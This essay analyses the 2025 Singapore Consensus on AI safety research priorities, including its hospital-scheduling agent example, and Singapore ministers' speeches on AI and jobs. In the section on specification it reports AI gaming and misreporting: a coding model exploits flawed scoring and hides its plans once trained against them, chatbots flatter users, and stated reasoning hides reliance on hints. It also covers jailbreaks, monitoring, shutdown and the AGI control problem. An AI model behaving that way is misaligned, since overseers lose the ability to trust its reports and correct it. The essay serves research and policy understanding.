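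The best reply to this objection is that the organisers claimed less than the title implies. They wanted to show substantial agreement about technical research, and 100 specialists are better evidence of that than a representative sample of humanity would be. The group was also more varied than the objection suggests. One author, Rumman Chowdhury, is best known for testing AI systems for bias and other present-day harms. Humane Intelligence, the organisation she co-founded, had worked with Singapore on a multilingual exercise across the Asia-Pacific to find faults in AI models.

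SCAI calls the Consensus a "living document" and invites comments from researchers anywhere. Three non-profit groups, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, later held a workshop in Singapore with IMDA's support and asked participants what the Consensus was missing and what should change. Participants did not need to have read it beforehand, according to the invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, but the hosts had to approve each registration. The page showed 38 people attending. The workshop made the process more open, but it did little for researchers far from Singapore.

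IMDA's own officials wrote that research should take account of Southeast Asia's needs, and that the region had AI governance concerns beyond the Consensus's priorities. Teo also seemed to accept the criticism. She asked the AI community to "broaden participation" when she opened the conference that led to the second version, because few countries shape frontier AI while many societies will feel its effects (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

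The objection therefore holds against anyone who presents the report as the world's view of AI safety, but it does not show that the priorities are wrong. To show that, a critic would need to identify an important line of research that the participants left out because of who they were. The most likely candidates are questions about who benefits from AI or who decides how a country uses it, which are outside the report's technical scope. The delegates of 2023 had included both kinds of question.

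### A text that binds nobody

The Consensus is a research report, not a treaty, a law or even one of IMDA's voluntary frameworks. No government or company signed it, and it does not commit laboratories to follow its priorities.

The Consensus's political standing comes mostly from the Asia Tech x Singapore summit on 28 May. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, Teo (2025) said the Consensus would be the basis of a ministers' meeting that afternoon and would shape her own thinking about policy. Ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations then met in private. Technical experts explained the three areas of research, and the discussion moved on to practical steps such as impact assessments and incident reporting.

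The record of that meeting is a summary by its chair, Teo. According to *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (Teo, 2025), the participants "acknowledged" the Consensus as "an important document to drive future global conversations". Diplomats choose such verbs carefully. Acknowledging a document means recognising that it exists and deserves attention, while endorsing or adopting it would mean accepting its contents. The participants also stressed the need for joint research by industry and universities with government funding, but the summary mentions no sum, deadline or named contributor.

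One reply to this objection is that no stronger report was possible. The Paris declaration was not binding either, and two important governments still refused to sign it. Singapore asked scientists for their professional opinion instead of asking states to sign. The resulting text carries the names of Chinese and American scientists but commits neither country.

A research agenda can work without the force of law if funders pay for the projects and scientists choose to do them. There is a little evidence that funders are willing. In May 2026 Teo said she was encouraged by offers of funding for research that participants had prioritised through the Consensus, but she did not name the funders or the amounts. Most conference reports achieve less than this in a year, but without those details it is impossible to tell how much research the Consensus has caused.

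Neither reply addresses a danger that research alone cannot remove: a company may know how to test a model properly but release it untested because a competitor is about to do the same. For this reason, Tegmark's hopes went further than the report. He told Davies that he wanted governments to treat AI like biotechnology, where each country has safety standards and a new drug must pass trials before anyone can sell it. Such a system needs good tests, which the Consensus might help produce, and a government willing to refuse products that fail them.

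## What the 2025 Singapore Consensus asks researchers to do

The Singapore Consensus lists unsolved technical problems over about 30 pages, with notes on why each one matters and what researchers might try next. SCAI limited it to general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots, AI agents and models that handle images and sound, but not chess programs. The paper calls for research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and it leaves out research on AI policy.

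Few of the problems in the Singapore Consensus were new. It drew them from the January 2025 report that Bengio chaired and from research agendas published separately by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British and American governments and academics. Its contribution was to fit them into one scheme that scientists from rival countries could accept.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys an AI agent to run its schedule. The agent is a large language model with access to the booking system, staff rota and text-message service. It assigns operating theatres, moves appointments when a surgeon is ill and tells patients about changes. It could postpone an urgent operation, though it poses no threat to humanity.

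### Defence in depth

SCAI built the agenda around defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause a disaster. The idea comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which compares it to infection control. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they prevent a lot of disease. For AI, the three layers are assessing a system's risks, building it well and controlling it once it is in use.

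Suppose the hospital has three safeguards against faults in the agent. Engineers test it before installation, a simple program checks every change to the schedule, and a senior nurse reads the list each morning. Each safeguard misses 10% of faults. If they fail independently, then out of 1,000 faults the tests miss 100, the program misses 10 of those, and the nurse misses one of those 10, so the combined failure rate is 0.1%.

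Now suppose their failures are perfectly correlated, so that all three miss the same 100 faults. The combined miss rate is then 10%, and the program and the nurse add nothing. Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 faults arise because a patient's record gives the wrong level of urgency. The engineers, the program and the nurse all rely on that record, so they all miss those 20. Each also independently misses 80 of the other 980, and on average about half a fault gets past all three that way. In total, about 20.5 faults in 1,000 get through, some 20 times as many as in the independent case, even though each safeguard still misses 100.

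Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made the same comparison with ten safeguards. The chance that all ten would fail was one in ten billion if their failures were independent and one in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They then did a theoretical check of seven methods of aligning AI against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the methods would fail under the same conditions. If they are right, funders should often prefer a less reliable safeguard with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest. A second AI model may be a poor safeguard for this reason. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

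The Singapore Consensus comes closest to addressing this problem when it proposes combining several methods of control and measuring their joint chance of success. The *International AI Safety Report* had already warned that defence in depth was unlikely to be enough on its own. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers had made progress with layered safeguards, but attackers still got past them at a high rate.

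### Risk assessment

A hospital manager deciding whether to switch the agent on needs to know how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm could be. Nobody can yet estimate either very precisely. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given dangerous ability or behaviour.

Testing is difficult partly because tests are simpler than real life. The agent could score 98% on a benchmark with tidy patient records and a fixed list of staff, but still fail when two surgeons call in sick and half the records are incomplete. Small changes in a test's design can also produce very different results, as researchers found when they tried to measure the values of AI systems. The contributors want automated tests that keep changing, with enough secrecy to stop developers from gaming them. They also want agreed "red lines", which are results bad enough to require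 action.

The Singapore Consensus treats measurement as a science in its own right, called metrology. A good test has to measure a real ability rather than skill at taking tests, and its results have to hold outside the laboratory. It also has to capture the right concept, which is hard for something like deception. Insurers already quantify risk, but their methods work best for losses with a price and can miss harm that arises when several risks interact. Better measurement would let engineers work with smaller safety margins.

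The Singapore Consensus recommends studying how a system affects people through field tests that begin small, as drug trials do. The hospital might use the agent in one clinic for three months and compare missed appointments there with those in a similar clinic. To study misuse, researchers make a similar comparison in "uplift studies", which measure how well people do at a dangerous task with and without an AI's help. The effects worth studying include those on jobs, inequality, privacy, mental health and education.

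Some harms are too serious to wait for. Bengio's report described an "evidence dilemma": early action may waste effort on a risk that never appears, but waiting for proof may make it too late to act. By preferring to watch before legislating, Teo accepts the risk of acting too late. The Singapore Consensus suggests borrowing methods from nuclear safety and aviation for studying accidents that have not happened yet. In a "bow-tie" analysis, for example, a hospital would write "urgent operation postponed" in the middle of a page, with every plausible cause on the left and every consequence on the right. It could then look for causes that no safeguard blocks.

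What a system can do differs from what it tends to do. An agent with full access to the booking system can delete every appointment, but the manager wants to know whether it ever would. Both are hard to establish in advance. Researchers discovered only after one model's release that it consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users put the request in an unusual format.

Outside auditors could help, but developers worry about their trade secrets, and auditors worry that developers will prepare for the test. SCAI's report includes research on infrastructure that would let auditors run tests without direct access to the model's internal parameters, and without the developer learning exactly which tests they ran. The report also calls for assessments of organisations. If a technician notices that the agent has started double-booking theatres, somebody senior has to hear about it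 and be willing to act.

The last subject under risk assessment is loss of control. It can happen passively, when people hand over decisions and cannot take them back, or actively, when a system works against attempts to control it. The hospital would suffer a small version of the passive kind if its managers spent three years approving every schedule unread while the staff who knew how to write one left. In 2025 the contributors judged that AI was not yet capable enough for a real loss of control, although some systems had shown relevant behaviour in tests. They wanted researchers to estimate how likely each of the most promising control methods was to succeed.

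If all this research succeeds, the hospital manager will receive a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is safe enough for its job. An independent auditor could tell her that the agent would make a dangerous mistake in at most, say, one of every 50,000 bookings, and she would know how far to trust that number.

### Developing trustworthy, secure and reliable systems

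The agenda's second area is about building the agent properly, because measuring a fault does not remove it. It follows the order in which safety engineers work, which is to specify what the system should do, design it to do that, and verify that it does.

Specifying what an agent should do is hard. If the hospital tells the agent to minimise the average waiting time, the agent could follow the instruction exactly by filling the theatres with quick, minor operations and leaving the long ones until last. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the Singapore Consensus compares it to the story of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Real models already do it. Chatbots that learn from users' approval can start to flatter them. One coding model wrote "let's hack" before it exploited flaws in the scoring of its work, and when the developer trained it not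 to make such plans, it learned to disguise them.

One priority is to design systems that treat an instruction as incomplete evidence of what people want. A system that schedules surgery, for example, might notice that keeping average waits short conflicts with operating promptly on cancer patients, and ask a manager which matters more. But surgeons want long blocks of theatre time, nurses want predictable shifts, and patients want to be seen soon. The Singapore Consensus calls this kind of disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable". It asks researchers to look instead for procedures that people accept as fair, drawing on voting and on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a decision.

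Design begins with training data. Developers train models on so much text from the internet that nobody can check it all, and researchers have found that harmful text in the data sometimes makes the finished model less safe and sometimes safer. Developers can also train a model on inputs designed to make it fail, but hostile users still routinely get past the defences. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect, because anybody with a copy can often undo the safety training with a little further training.

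Another option is to leave out abilities that a job doesn't require. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes between autonomy, generality, and intelligence at a particular task. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little of the other two. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at one task. Both are easy to control, whereas a system with all three properties is the hardest to control. The hospital could buy an agent that proposes a schedule but cannot change any bookings, or one that can handle rotas but little else.

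The most ambitious design work aims at systems that engineers can prove to be safe. An AI might write an ordinary computer program for assigning operating theatres, and engineers could then prove that it never puts two operations in the same room at once. This approach suits tasks that somebody can state exactly. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a physicist, who could typically write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way she does.

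Such a proof gives certainty only if its assumptions are true, and in 2025 no method could provide strong assurance about the behaviour of a whole frontier model. SCAI's report therefore includes several weaker kinds of verification. Testers can attack the system or place it among other AI agents. The hospital's agent might behave well alone, but it and the ambulance service's agent might keep moving their bookings in response to each other. Interpretability researchers try to see how a model represents ideas internally. People can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, though it does not always reflect how the model reached the answer. In experiments, models have presented a logical argument when they had relied on a hint, such as the right answer always being B.

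Researchers also need to know whether such checks work. They can build a model with a known flaw and see whether a check finds it, much as medical researchers give mice a disease before testing a treatment. The Singapore Consensus rarely says that a subject gets too little attention, but it cites a survey that found this work under-represented.

Research in the second area would succeed if it produced an agent that pursues the hospital's real aims even under difficult conditions. Its makers could also give figures for its failure rate, as jet engine makers do.

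### Control: monitoring and intervention

Even a well-built agent will sometimes go wrong in a real hospital. The third area, control, covers how people notice this and what they can do next. In engineering, "control" means watching a system and correcting it, often continuously, as a thermostat does.

The hospital could monitor the agent's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. Researchers need to find ways to catch real faults at a reasonable cost and with few false alarms, since staff who receive 50 warnings a day will soon ignore them. The Singapore Consensus also suggests dividing a complex system into parts with narrow jobs, so that people can inspect the information passing between them. One part of the hospital's system might predict cancellations while another assigns rooms. Researchers had done little to test this idea by 2025.

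The Singapore Consensus calls for research on how to shut an AI system down and hand over its critical tasks safely. If a hospital switched off the system that runs its scheduling, for example, something else would have to take over the day's operations. The Consensus also calls for better ways to decide when a person must approve an action, and for a measure of how much control human operators really have, since a nurse who gets four seconds to approve each scheduling change may have very little control despite being formally in charge.

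The Singapore Consensus covers very capable systems that might resist control under a separate heading. It asks researchers to study whether weaker systems can reliably supervise stronger ones, and how to design an agent that lets an authorised person correct it or shut it down. They would also study whether an AI that does not act in the world could check the actions of one that does, by estimating the probability that each action is unsafe. Human supervision may have limits in principle because, under Ashby's law from the science of control systems, a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls.

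Some problems are visible only across the AI ecosystem. Suppose 40 hospitals use agents built on the same model, and each sees one odd cancellation a month. No hospital would suspect a pattern. The Singapore Consensus therefore calls for research on logging what agents do, and on ways for an agent to prove its identity when it contacts another organisation's computers. It also calls for better tools for tracing AI-generated content and copies of open-weight models. People can remove watermarks, the hidden marks that identify pictures or text as AI-generated, but the Consensus argues that watermarks are still useful, just as police fingerprinting is useful even though criminals can evade it.

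The 2025 Consensus devotes a single paragraph to society's resilience. The contributors warn that harm from AI may cascade through society rather than occur as one clear event. They ask how to strengthen economic, biological and information security, how institutions should adapt to more autonomous AI, and how to coordinate the response to an accident. A resilient health service, for example, would have staff who could run the day's operations from a printed list, and a neighbouring hospital ready to take emergencies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made resilience a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

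If the research on control works, a failure will be fairly uneventful. If the agent starts making mistakes at 9:00, somebody will notice by 9:10. Staff will switch it off without losing the day's list, and the other 39 hospitals will know what went wrong by the end of the week.

### Areas of mutual interest

The other hospitals may learn about the fault only if the agent's developer is willing to tell its competitors. The Singapore Consensus uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with rivals. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete to sell aircraft but collaborate on safety information and standards. The Singapore Consensus argues that no company or country gains from AI accidents or AI-assisted crime, because they would damage everyone.

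They give four main examples:

- Developers could agree on the test results that make a risk unacceptable.
- A company or country that found a new system useful to criminals everywhere could warn the others.
- Competitors could pool their records of serious incidents.
- They could also compare which ways of managing risk had worked and which had failed.

The Singapore Consensus says that sharing a method for testing a dangerous ability may be sensible, but that a method for drawing out more of the ability could be too sensitive to share.

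The idea comes largely from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who looked for Cold War precedents in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

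AI safety research is not always easy to separate from other AI research. Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways cooperation could backfire. Joint work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, or expose secrets such as the weak points of a country's power grid. A partner might also plant a hidden flaw in shared software.

They judged verification methods and common protocols to be the easiest subjects for cooperation. Verification here means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and it need not make anybody's AI more capable. Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. Both carry some risk, because inspectors at a data centre may see things unrelated to the inspection, and countries sometimes shape international standards to favour their own companies. Sharing infrastructure is harder, since a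 partner could use the same computers to build more powerful AI. Joint evaluations can also involve national secrets, especially if they concern biological or nuclear weapons.

The Consensus is somewhat more optimistic, listing risk evaluations among the promising subjects for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues found evaluations more challenging, though they did not advise against trying. Bengio and Mindermann worked on both documents, so the two are not independent evidence that rivals can cooperate. Some of the proposals would still be easy to carry out. For example, the developer of the hospital's agent could report that the agent had double-booked theatres, and under what conditions, without revealing how the model was trained or how the fault was fixed.

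### Where AGI, superintelligence and dates appear

Wong and Teo did not use the term AGI in their main speeches and interviews from December 2023 to March 2025, but the scientists Singapore hosted did. The main text of the Consensus uses the term in five places, two of which also cover artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Part of the Consensus | Use of the terms | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
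| Glossary | AGI is "AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans". ASI is "AI that can accomplish any cognitive work far beyond human level". | Nothing. The drafters say that the definitions only fix their own usage. |
| Loss-of-control risk | AGI is an example of an advanced system that might come to operate outside human control. | How much attention this risk deserves. |
| Specification | The last sentence refers readers to research on "the AGI control problem". | Nothing. It is a cross-reference. |
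| Avoiding hazardous capabilities | A diagram presents AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence. | Little. Removing one of the three also makes less capable systems easier to control. |
| Control | One heading is "AGI and ASI control problem". The text below it mentions superhuman systems and agents that broadly outperform people. | Much of the research under that heading. |

Several works in the reference list also have AGI or superintelligence in their titles.

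According to the glossary, an AGI would also be highly autonomous and could do most economically valuable remote work as well as people can. This definition combines Hassabis's emphasis on cognitive tasks with OpenAI's emphasis on economic value. The word "remote" excludes physical jobs, the narrowing Melanie Mitchell described.

The only timeline in the Singapore Consensus is a quotation from Bengio's report, in the passage on loss of control. Experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control of AI "within the next several years". Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. The passage gives no date for the arrival of AGI. The Singapore Consensus makes no forecast of its own, though it lists predicting AI progress among the subjects that need research.

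Most of the agenda would still be useful if AGI never arrived. The heading on AGI and ASI would lose much of its purpose, and loss of control would be a smaller worry. But the hospital would still need valid tests, an agent that interpreted its instructions correctly, and a safe way to switch that agent off.

If AGI were only two years away, every item on the Consensus's list would still be worth studying, but researchers could not finish them all in time. They might improve audits and incident reports within two years. Mathematical guarantees would probably take longer, because that work is still in its early stages, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. A government that expected AGI soon should therefore spend its research money differently from one that did not, but the Consensus offers little guidance on what either should fund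 first.

### Objections to the content

SCAI gave "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal of the conference, but the Consensus identifies areas much more than it ranks them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) includes it among several good overviews of the field that did not try to rank research directions.

They produced their own ranking by asking 53 experts to rate items from a list of 105 research areas. The experts scored each item from one to five on whether solving the problem would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The two average scores were then multiplied. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25 out of a possible 25. Tests for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, with 20.22.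 The Consensus mentions predicting progress in AI abilities as one item in a longer sentence about forecasting, and does not identify it as a top priority for funding.

However, the evidence for the ranking is weak. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked subject, and about nine in ten of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited did not take part. A funder who treated the order as settled could make worse decisions than one who had only an unranked list.

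The 2025 Consensus gives no explicit reason for leaving out a ranking. It does say that it aims to include suggestions from universities, companies and civil society, and to record points of broad agreement. Leaving out a ranking was probably necessary to get so many people to agree so quickly, because some specialists would have had to sign a document that placed their own field near the bottom. Experts can rank problems when asked, though. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 experts and lists the ten most important and ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also names the subjects it considers most urgent.

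The lack of a budget is easier to excuse, because the contributors took part as individuals and could not commit their employers' money. They call for "accelerated investment" so that safety research can keep pace with commercial development, but name no sum or funder. They could still have indicated which problems needed one good team for a year and which needed a new institute. O'Brien and colleagues did a rough version of this by identifying eight subjects, in security engineering and in understanding how models work internally, that experts rated as highly important but unlikely to yield much for $10 million in two years.

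The contributors left out policy deliberately, explaining that technical solutions were "necessary" but "not sufficient" for safety, which would also depend on how people chose to manage AI. The 2026 edition describes the Consensus as "not a policy document". On governance, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by IMDA officials, points to the separate ASEAN guides on AI governance and ethics. Leaving out policy also had a diplomatic advantage. Bucknall and colleagues warn that international work on protocols can become politicised and lose scientific rigour, and the same might have happened to a debate about regulation in Singapore.

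*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against such limits, on the grounds that defining AI safety as engineering, or as preventing catastrophes, excludes experts who know how AI harms people in practice and makes people worse at reducing harm. The objection about catastrophes does not apply to the Consensus, which covers privacy, inequality and mental health. Its contributors also address ethics to some extent, asking how AI systems can respect the law and how to settle disagreements between the people these systems affect.

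The part about engineering is more revealing, because several of the technical problems depend on answers to political questions. Researchers could find that the hospital's agent cuts the average wait by two weeks but causes more missed appointments among patients who speak little English. They could measure both effects precisely, but they could not determine from research alone whether the tradeoff was acceptable. Until that is decided, nobody can set the threshold at which the hospital should switch the agent off.

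## May 2025 to August 2026: ministers present AI as a general-purpose technology

The Singapore Consensus, which came from a meeting of scientists in Singapore in April 2025, has a separate heading for AGI and superintelligence. Over the next sixteen months, though, Wong compared AI with computers, the internet and the electric dynamo, and both he and Teo talked mostly about how companies could use it and what it would do to jobs.

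Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for an invention that spreads through most industries and leads to many further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. General-purpose AI is a different idea, since a general-purpose technology can be a fairly simple machine.

Teo concentrated on adoption when she presented the Consensus at the Asia Tech x Singapore summit on 28 May 2025. She recalled the "obsession" with access to AI chips in late 2023 and said that demand now needed more nurturing than supply. About 50,000 public officers, a third of the total, used the government's own version of ChatGPT each month. She called AI "inherently probabilistic", meaning its answers can vary and are sometimes wrong, and said that safety science had a long way to go. She also warned of a race "against powerful incentives to take excessive risks with AI". The warning could apply to the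 frontier laboratories, but she named none and did not say how capable their systems might become.

### Why the dynamo took decades

Wong gave his fullest account on 29 July 2025, at a conference held by the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, and the Singapore Business Federation. The veteran diplomat Tommy Koh told him that university graduates were already struggling to find jobs and asked how technology would affect employment. Wong (2025), in *PM Lawrence Wong's Dialogue at the IPS-SBF Conference*, replied that AI was a general-purpose technology, "just as computers and the Internet were".

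He argued that a country gains more by using a technology widely than by inventing it. Germany had the best chemists at the start of the 20th century, but the United States made chemical engineering a university subject, trained a broad base of workers and built a bigger industry. The electric dynamo took decades to raise manufacturing productivity.

The delay occurred because many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and left the belts, shafts and floor plan as they were. The big gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Wong thought most people were at a similarly early stage with AI, because they used it much as they used Google. He wanted companies to redesign their work around it, and described a chief executive who had told his managers to set aside days or even weeks to think about nothing else.

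If AI follows this pattern, it will change the economy over many years, because companies reorganise slowly even when machines improve quickly. Some jobs will disappear, but higher productivity will pay for new and better ones. The government's role is to spread the technology and help workers move to new jobs. Wong thought Singapore was small enough to do this "company by company". Before a technology arrived, employers, unions and officials could agree on how to redesign jobs, retrain people and pace the change.

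He said that new technology had usually created better jobs, but that this was a historical fact and "not an economic law". He saw good reasons to worry that AI would be different, because it could do so many of the things people do.

Less than three weeks later, Wong (2025) made the comparison to a national audience in *National Day Rally 2025*, the prime minister's main speech of the year. He recalled taking his first computer class at a community centre during the national computerisation drive of the 1980s. He said that AI could not reliably solve basic maths problems five years earlier, but had now won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He expected it to keep improving and said it could replace "even entire jobs".

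His economic strategy was "jobs, jobs, and jobs". He offered the port operator PSA as a model because it had retrained crane operators to supervise several cranes at once remotely, which made the work safer and better paid. The example is good evidence that retraining helps the workers who stay. It is weaker evidence about how many can stay, because the port now needs fewer operators per crane and can maintain total employment only if it grows enough.

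### What AGI would do to the comparison

Some laboratory leaders expect AGI between 2027 and 2030. If they are right, and AGI then replaces most cognitive work within a few years, electricity is a poor guide to whether displaced workers will find new jobs. Factory workers displaced by electric machinery could become clerks because the machinery could not do clerical work. AGI could do most new office jobs as soon as they appeared. The economy would still become more productive, but the gains might go mainly to the owners of the AI systems.

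Retraining would also become riskier. Singapore pays people aged 40 and over up to S$3,000 a month for up to 24 months while they study full-time. A logistics worker who began a two-year data engineering course in August 2025 would finish in August 2027, when, on the earliest of these forecasts, an AGI could be used for the same work.

The best defence of Wong's comparison is that even a very capable AI would take time to adopt. A hospital with access to an AGI would still have to organise its records, satisfy regulators and persuade patients. AI researchers seem to expect a long delay like this. In the 2023 survey, their median date for full automation was 69 years later than their median date for machines that outperform humans.

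But the delay could be much shorter than it was for electricity. Nobody had to rebuild a factory to start using ChatGPT, and Wong pointed out that AI was already on everyone's phone. Unlike a dynamo, an AGI could also do much of the reorganising, such as cleaning up the hospital's records and writing the new procedures.

### Two remarks about hype

On 25 September 2025, at a summit run by the news company Semafor, a moderator asked Teo to separate the hype about AI from reality. Teo (2025), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the panel discussion*, answered with examples from industry. She said computing power had worried people at first but had not proved the main obstacle. Semiconductor makers were keen on AI that could predict faults because they lose a lot of money whenever a production tool stops. Companies particularly valued "AI bilingualists", she added, who understand both data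 science and the business they work in. She did not say which claims about AI were hype, so her answer does not show what she thought of predictions of AGI.

Wong spoke to the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, in Johannesburg on 23 November. The Straits Times' *Address concerns over AI's impact on jobs and livelihoods* paraphrases him as urging governments to be clear-eyed and look beyond the hype. The official summary, Ministry of Foreign Affairs Singapore's *Prime Minister and Minister for Finance Lawrence Wong's visit to Johannesburg* (2025), does not include this wording. The newspaper quoted him directly on AI's "real and longer-term potential" to improve government and raise productivity. He had just mentioned the excitement and massive investment around AI. He may have doubted the forecasts of AGI, or only thought that companies were spending too much too soon.

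### February 2026: sentient machines and "still a tool"

Darryl David asked what would protect the networks behind defence, finance and transport from a rogue sentient AI. MDDI replied on 3 February 2026 that it had no evidence of sentience in today's AI and had not studied the subject specifically. It added that any significant advance in AI would be "a global development". In the meantime, the government was relying on cybersecurity controls, access restrictions, monitoring and human oversight.

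These safeguards do not depend on whether a program can feel. Software without permission should be unable to change railway signals, whether it is a conscious AI, a virus or a faulty timetabling program. Sentience is also a poor guide to danger, because an AI agent with no feelings could still do a lot of damage. The weakness in MDDI's answer is that a sufficiently capable system might find a way around the access restrictions. The ministry did not say how capable AI would have to become before it reviewed them, and a global development could reach Singapore's networks very quickly.

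Nine days later, Wong made one of his stronger statements about AI's capabilities. In his Budget speech, published as Singapore Budget's *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*, he said the world was reaching a stage where AI systems could "write their own code and improve through iterative learning". People who expect AGI soon often make a similar point, because AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress. Wong instead concluded that AI was powerful but "still a tool", and that Singapore's advantage lay in using it quickly and responsibly rather than in building the largest frontier models.

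Most of the money and effort therefore went into adoption. For two years, companies could claim 400% tax deductions on AI spending, capped at S$50,000 a year. People who took selected AI courses would get premium AI tools free for six months. Training would begin with accountants and lawyers because AI was already changing white-collar work. An accountant could use AI for bookkeeping, for example, and spend more time advising clients or investigating fraud.

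Wong said that workers would be able to concentrate on tasks requiring judgment, creativity and human insight, which "cannot be replaced by machines". This forecast about the limits of AI is hard to reconcile with his prediction in December 2023 of machines with human-level cognitive abilities. He also promised that every Singaporean willing to adapt and learn would continue to secure a good job. The tax deductions and courses make sense without any view on AGI, but the promise holds only if AI stays worse than people at a lot of valuable work, or if customers keep paying for a human accountant when a machine is just as good.

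He repeated the promise for the whole economy when he closed the Budget debate on 26 February. He said Singapore would not have "jobless growth", in which output rises without creating good jobs, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore will avoid jobless growth amid AI push, says Lawrence Wong* (2026).

### May 2026: protecting workers instead of jobs

In *PM Lawrence Wong at May Day Rally 2026*, a speech to trade unionists on 1 May, Wong (2026) was more careful. He said he could not promise that there would be no disruption. Some jobs would disappear, and the pace would be "faster than anything we have seen before". He said the government might be unable to protect every job, "but we will protect every worker".

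He said AI agents could now plan and carry out complex tasks from start to finish, so one person could do administrative work that used to need a team. AI had written 25% of Google's new code two years earlier and was now writing 75%. Google was still paying top salaries to good software engineers, who now designed and supervised the code. This is some evidence that people remain useful when AI does most of a task. But Google can afford the best engineers, so its hiring is weak evidence about the prospects of junior programmers at ordinary companies.

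Wong compared AI this time with the spreadsheet. When he started work in the mid-1990s, offices suddenly needed fewer data-entry clerks but more accountants and analysts. He admitted that AI was far more powerful. If change is also faster than ever before, workers will not have decades to adapt, as they did with electricity, and their retraining will have to succeed much sooner.

One of Wong's examples was Tan Tock Seng Hospital, where senior nurses used to spend over an hour planning a duty roster because they had to balance skills, family needs and unpopular shifts. They worked with their union and with IT specialists to develop an AI tool that does it in 15 minutes. The tool went through several versions as the nurses worked out what they needed. Wong wanted to repeat this sort of cooperation across the economy through a new Tripartite Jobs Council of unions, employers and government.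 He was also merging the two state agencies for skills training and job matching.

*Can Singapores protect every worker doctrine take on AI* (2026), a commentary in The Straits Times, called the policy "a considered choice" to let the technology in and direct help to workers. Protecting particular jobs instead may leave people doing work that no customer wants. But the policy can protect every worker only if there are enough other jobs for them.

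When Parliament debated jobs in May, opposition MPs argued that AI was a structural threat to employment, meaning one that would remain after the economy recovered. Employers rehire when a recession ends, but a company that has handed its customer service to AI agents has little reason to hire the old team back. If many companies did this at once, training displaced workers would not be enough, because too many of them would be applying for the same vacancies.

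Wong had already set out the government's position. He accepted that jobs would disappear, which is much of the structural argument, and promised that growth would create better ones. So the dispute is mainly about whether new jobs will appear fast enough and whether AI will be able to do those too. Wong (2026) said in *National Day Message 2026* that the labour market was still stable in August. That is reassuring about AI's effect on jobs in 2026, but it cannot settle a disagreement about more capable systems.

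### Responsibility, airports and a labour shortage

On 13 May, Wong told young people that questions of responsibility, fairness and justice would always be "human questions, which humans must decide" (Wong, 2026, *PM Lawrence Wong at SGLaw200 Youth Forum*). Speaking about the law, he asked who should be accountable when AI makes a wrong diagnosis or a self-driving car kills somebody: the developer, the company that deployed the system or the person using it. He did not answer, but said that the law would have to rethink its assumptions about liability.

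In the Budget speech he had said that machines could not replace human judgment, but here he was saying that they should not, at least in matters of justice. The second claim would still hold if AGI arrived. A machine might predict better than any judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and citizens could still insist that a person decide whether to release him.

Teo told the Asia Tech x Singapore summit on 20 May 2026 that AI developments had accelerated worldwide, but she described the revised national strategy as a "double-click" rather than a reboot (Teo, 2026, *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*). The government would help 10,000 small and medium-sized companies to use AI. Its national missions covered four sectors that together produced over 40% of GDP. In aviation, a new terminal at Changi Airport would add capacity for about 50 million passengers a year over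 the next decade, and AI might then help to schedule take-offs and landings, which would be useful whether or not AGI arrived.

She was less confident about rules, saying that approaches to governing AI were "far from settled" while the stakes were rising. She listed risks from autonomous agents, cyber-attacks and the loss of trust in information, and feared that a few countries might keep most of the benefits. She said internationally recognised standards would take time, so Singapore would test its own guidance, including a framework for AI agents, and adjust it as it learned.

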